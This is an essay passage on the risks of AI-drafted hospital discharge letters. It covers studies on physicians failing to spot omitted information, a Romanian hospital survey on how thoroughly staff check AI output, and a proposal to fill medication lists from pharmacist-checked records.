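Physicians choose what to write in their private notes, so they have a fair idea of what is missing. With an AI-drafted letter, the physician has to notice what someone else left out, and the letter reads well without it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions planted by researchers. In another study it cites, clinicians with the source document beside them found about half.

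Once the physician has checked a spreadsheet formula, it also gives the same answer for the same numbers next month. An assistant can include apixaban in one draft and leave it out of the next, so a run of good letters doesn't justify reading the next one less carefully. Yet people do seem to become less careful. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, including 56 who used AI for documentation at least weekly, mostly ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries. On average, these users said they checked 70% of the output line by line, and those who trusted AI more checked less. Almost two-thirds had found an error that could have affected a patient. The figures are self-reported and from one hospital, but people are more likely to exaggerate their checking than to understate it.

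The best comparison is a junior doctor, who also drafts letters for the physician to sign. But a junior doctor has usually met the patient, can answer questions about the draft and works under a hospital's supervision. If the assistant leaves a drug out of a letter, it may miss the drug again when the physician asks whether anything was left out.

The comparison is weakest for the patients with whom the assistant helps most. April Liang, a Stanford physician who worked on the pilot, found the drafts especially useful for complex patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft included an anaemia she might otherwise not have passed on. A physician who has just met a patient is also the least able to notice what the draft missed.

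For the drug list, at least, the physician doesn't have to rely on noticing a mistake. The assistant can write the account of Mrs Doyle's stay and leave a space for her drugs. The hospital's record system then fills that space from the list a pharmacist has checked against what she took at home. That would have kept apixaban in her letter. It wouldn't catch a drug that everyone had missed since admission, so somebody still has to ask Mrs Doyle or her son what she takes.
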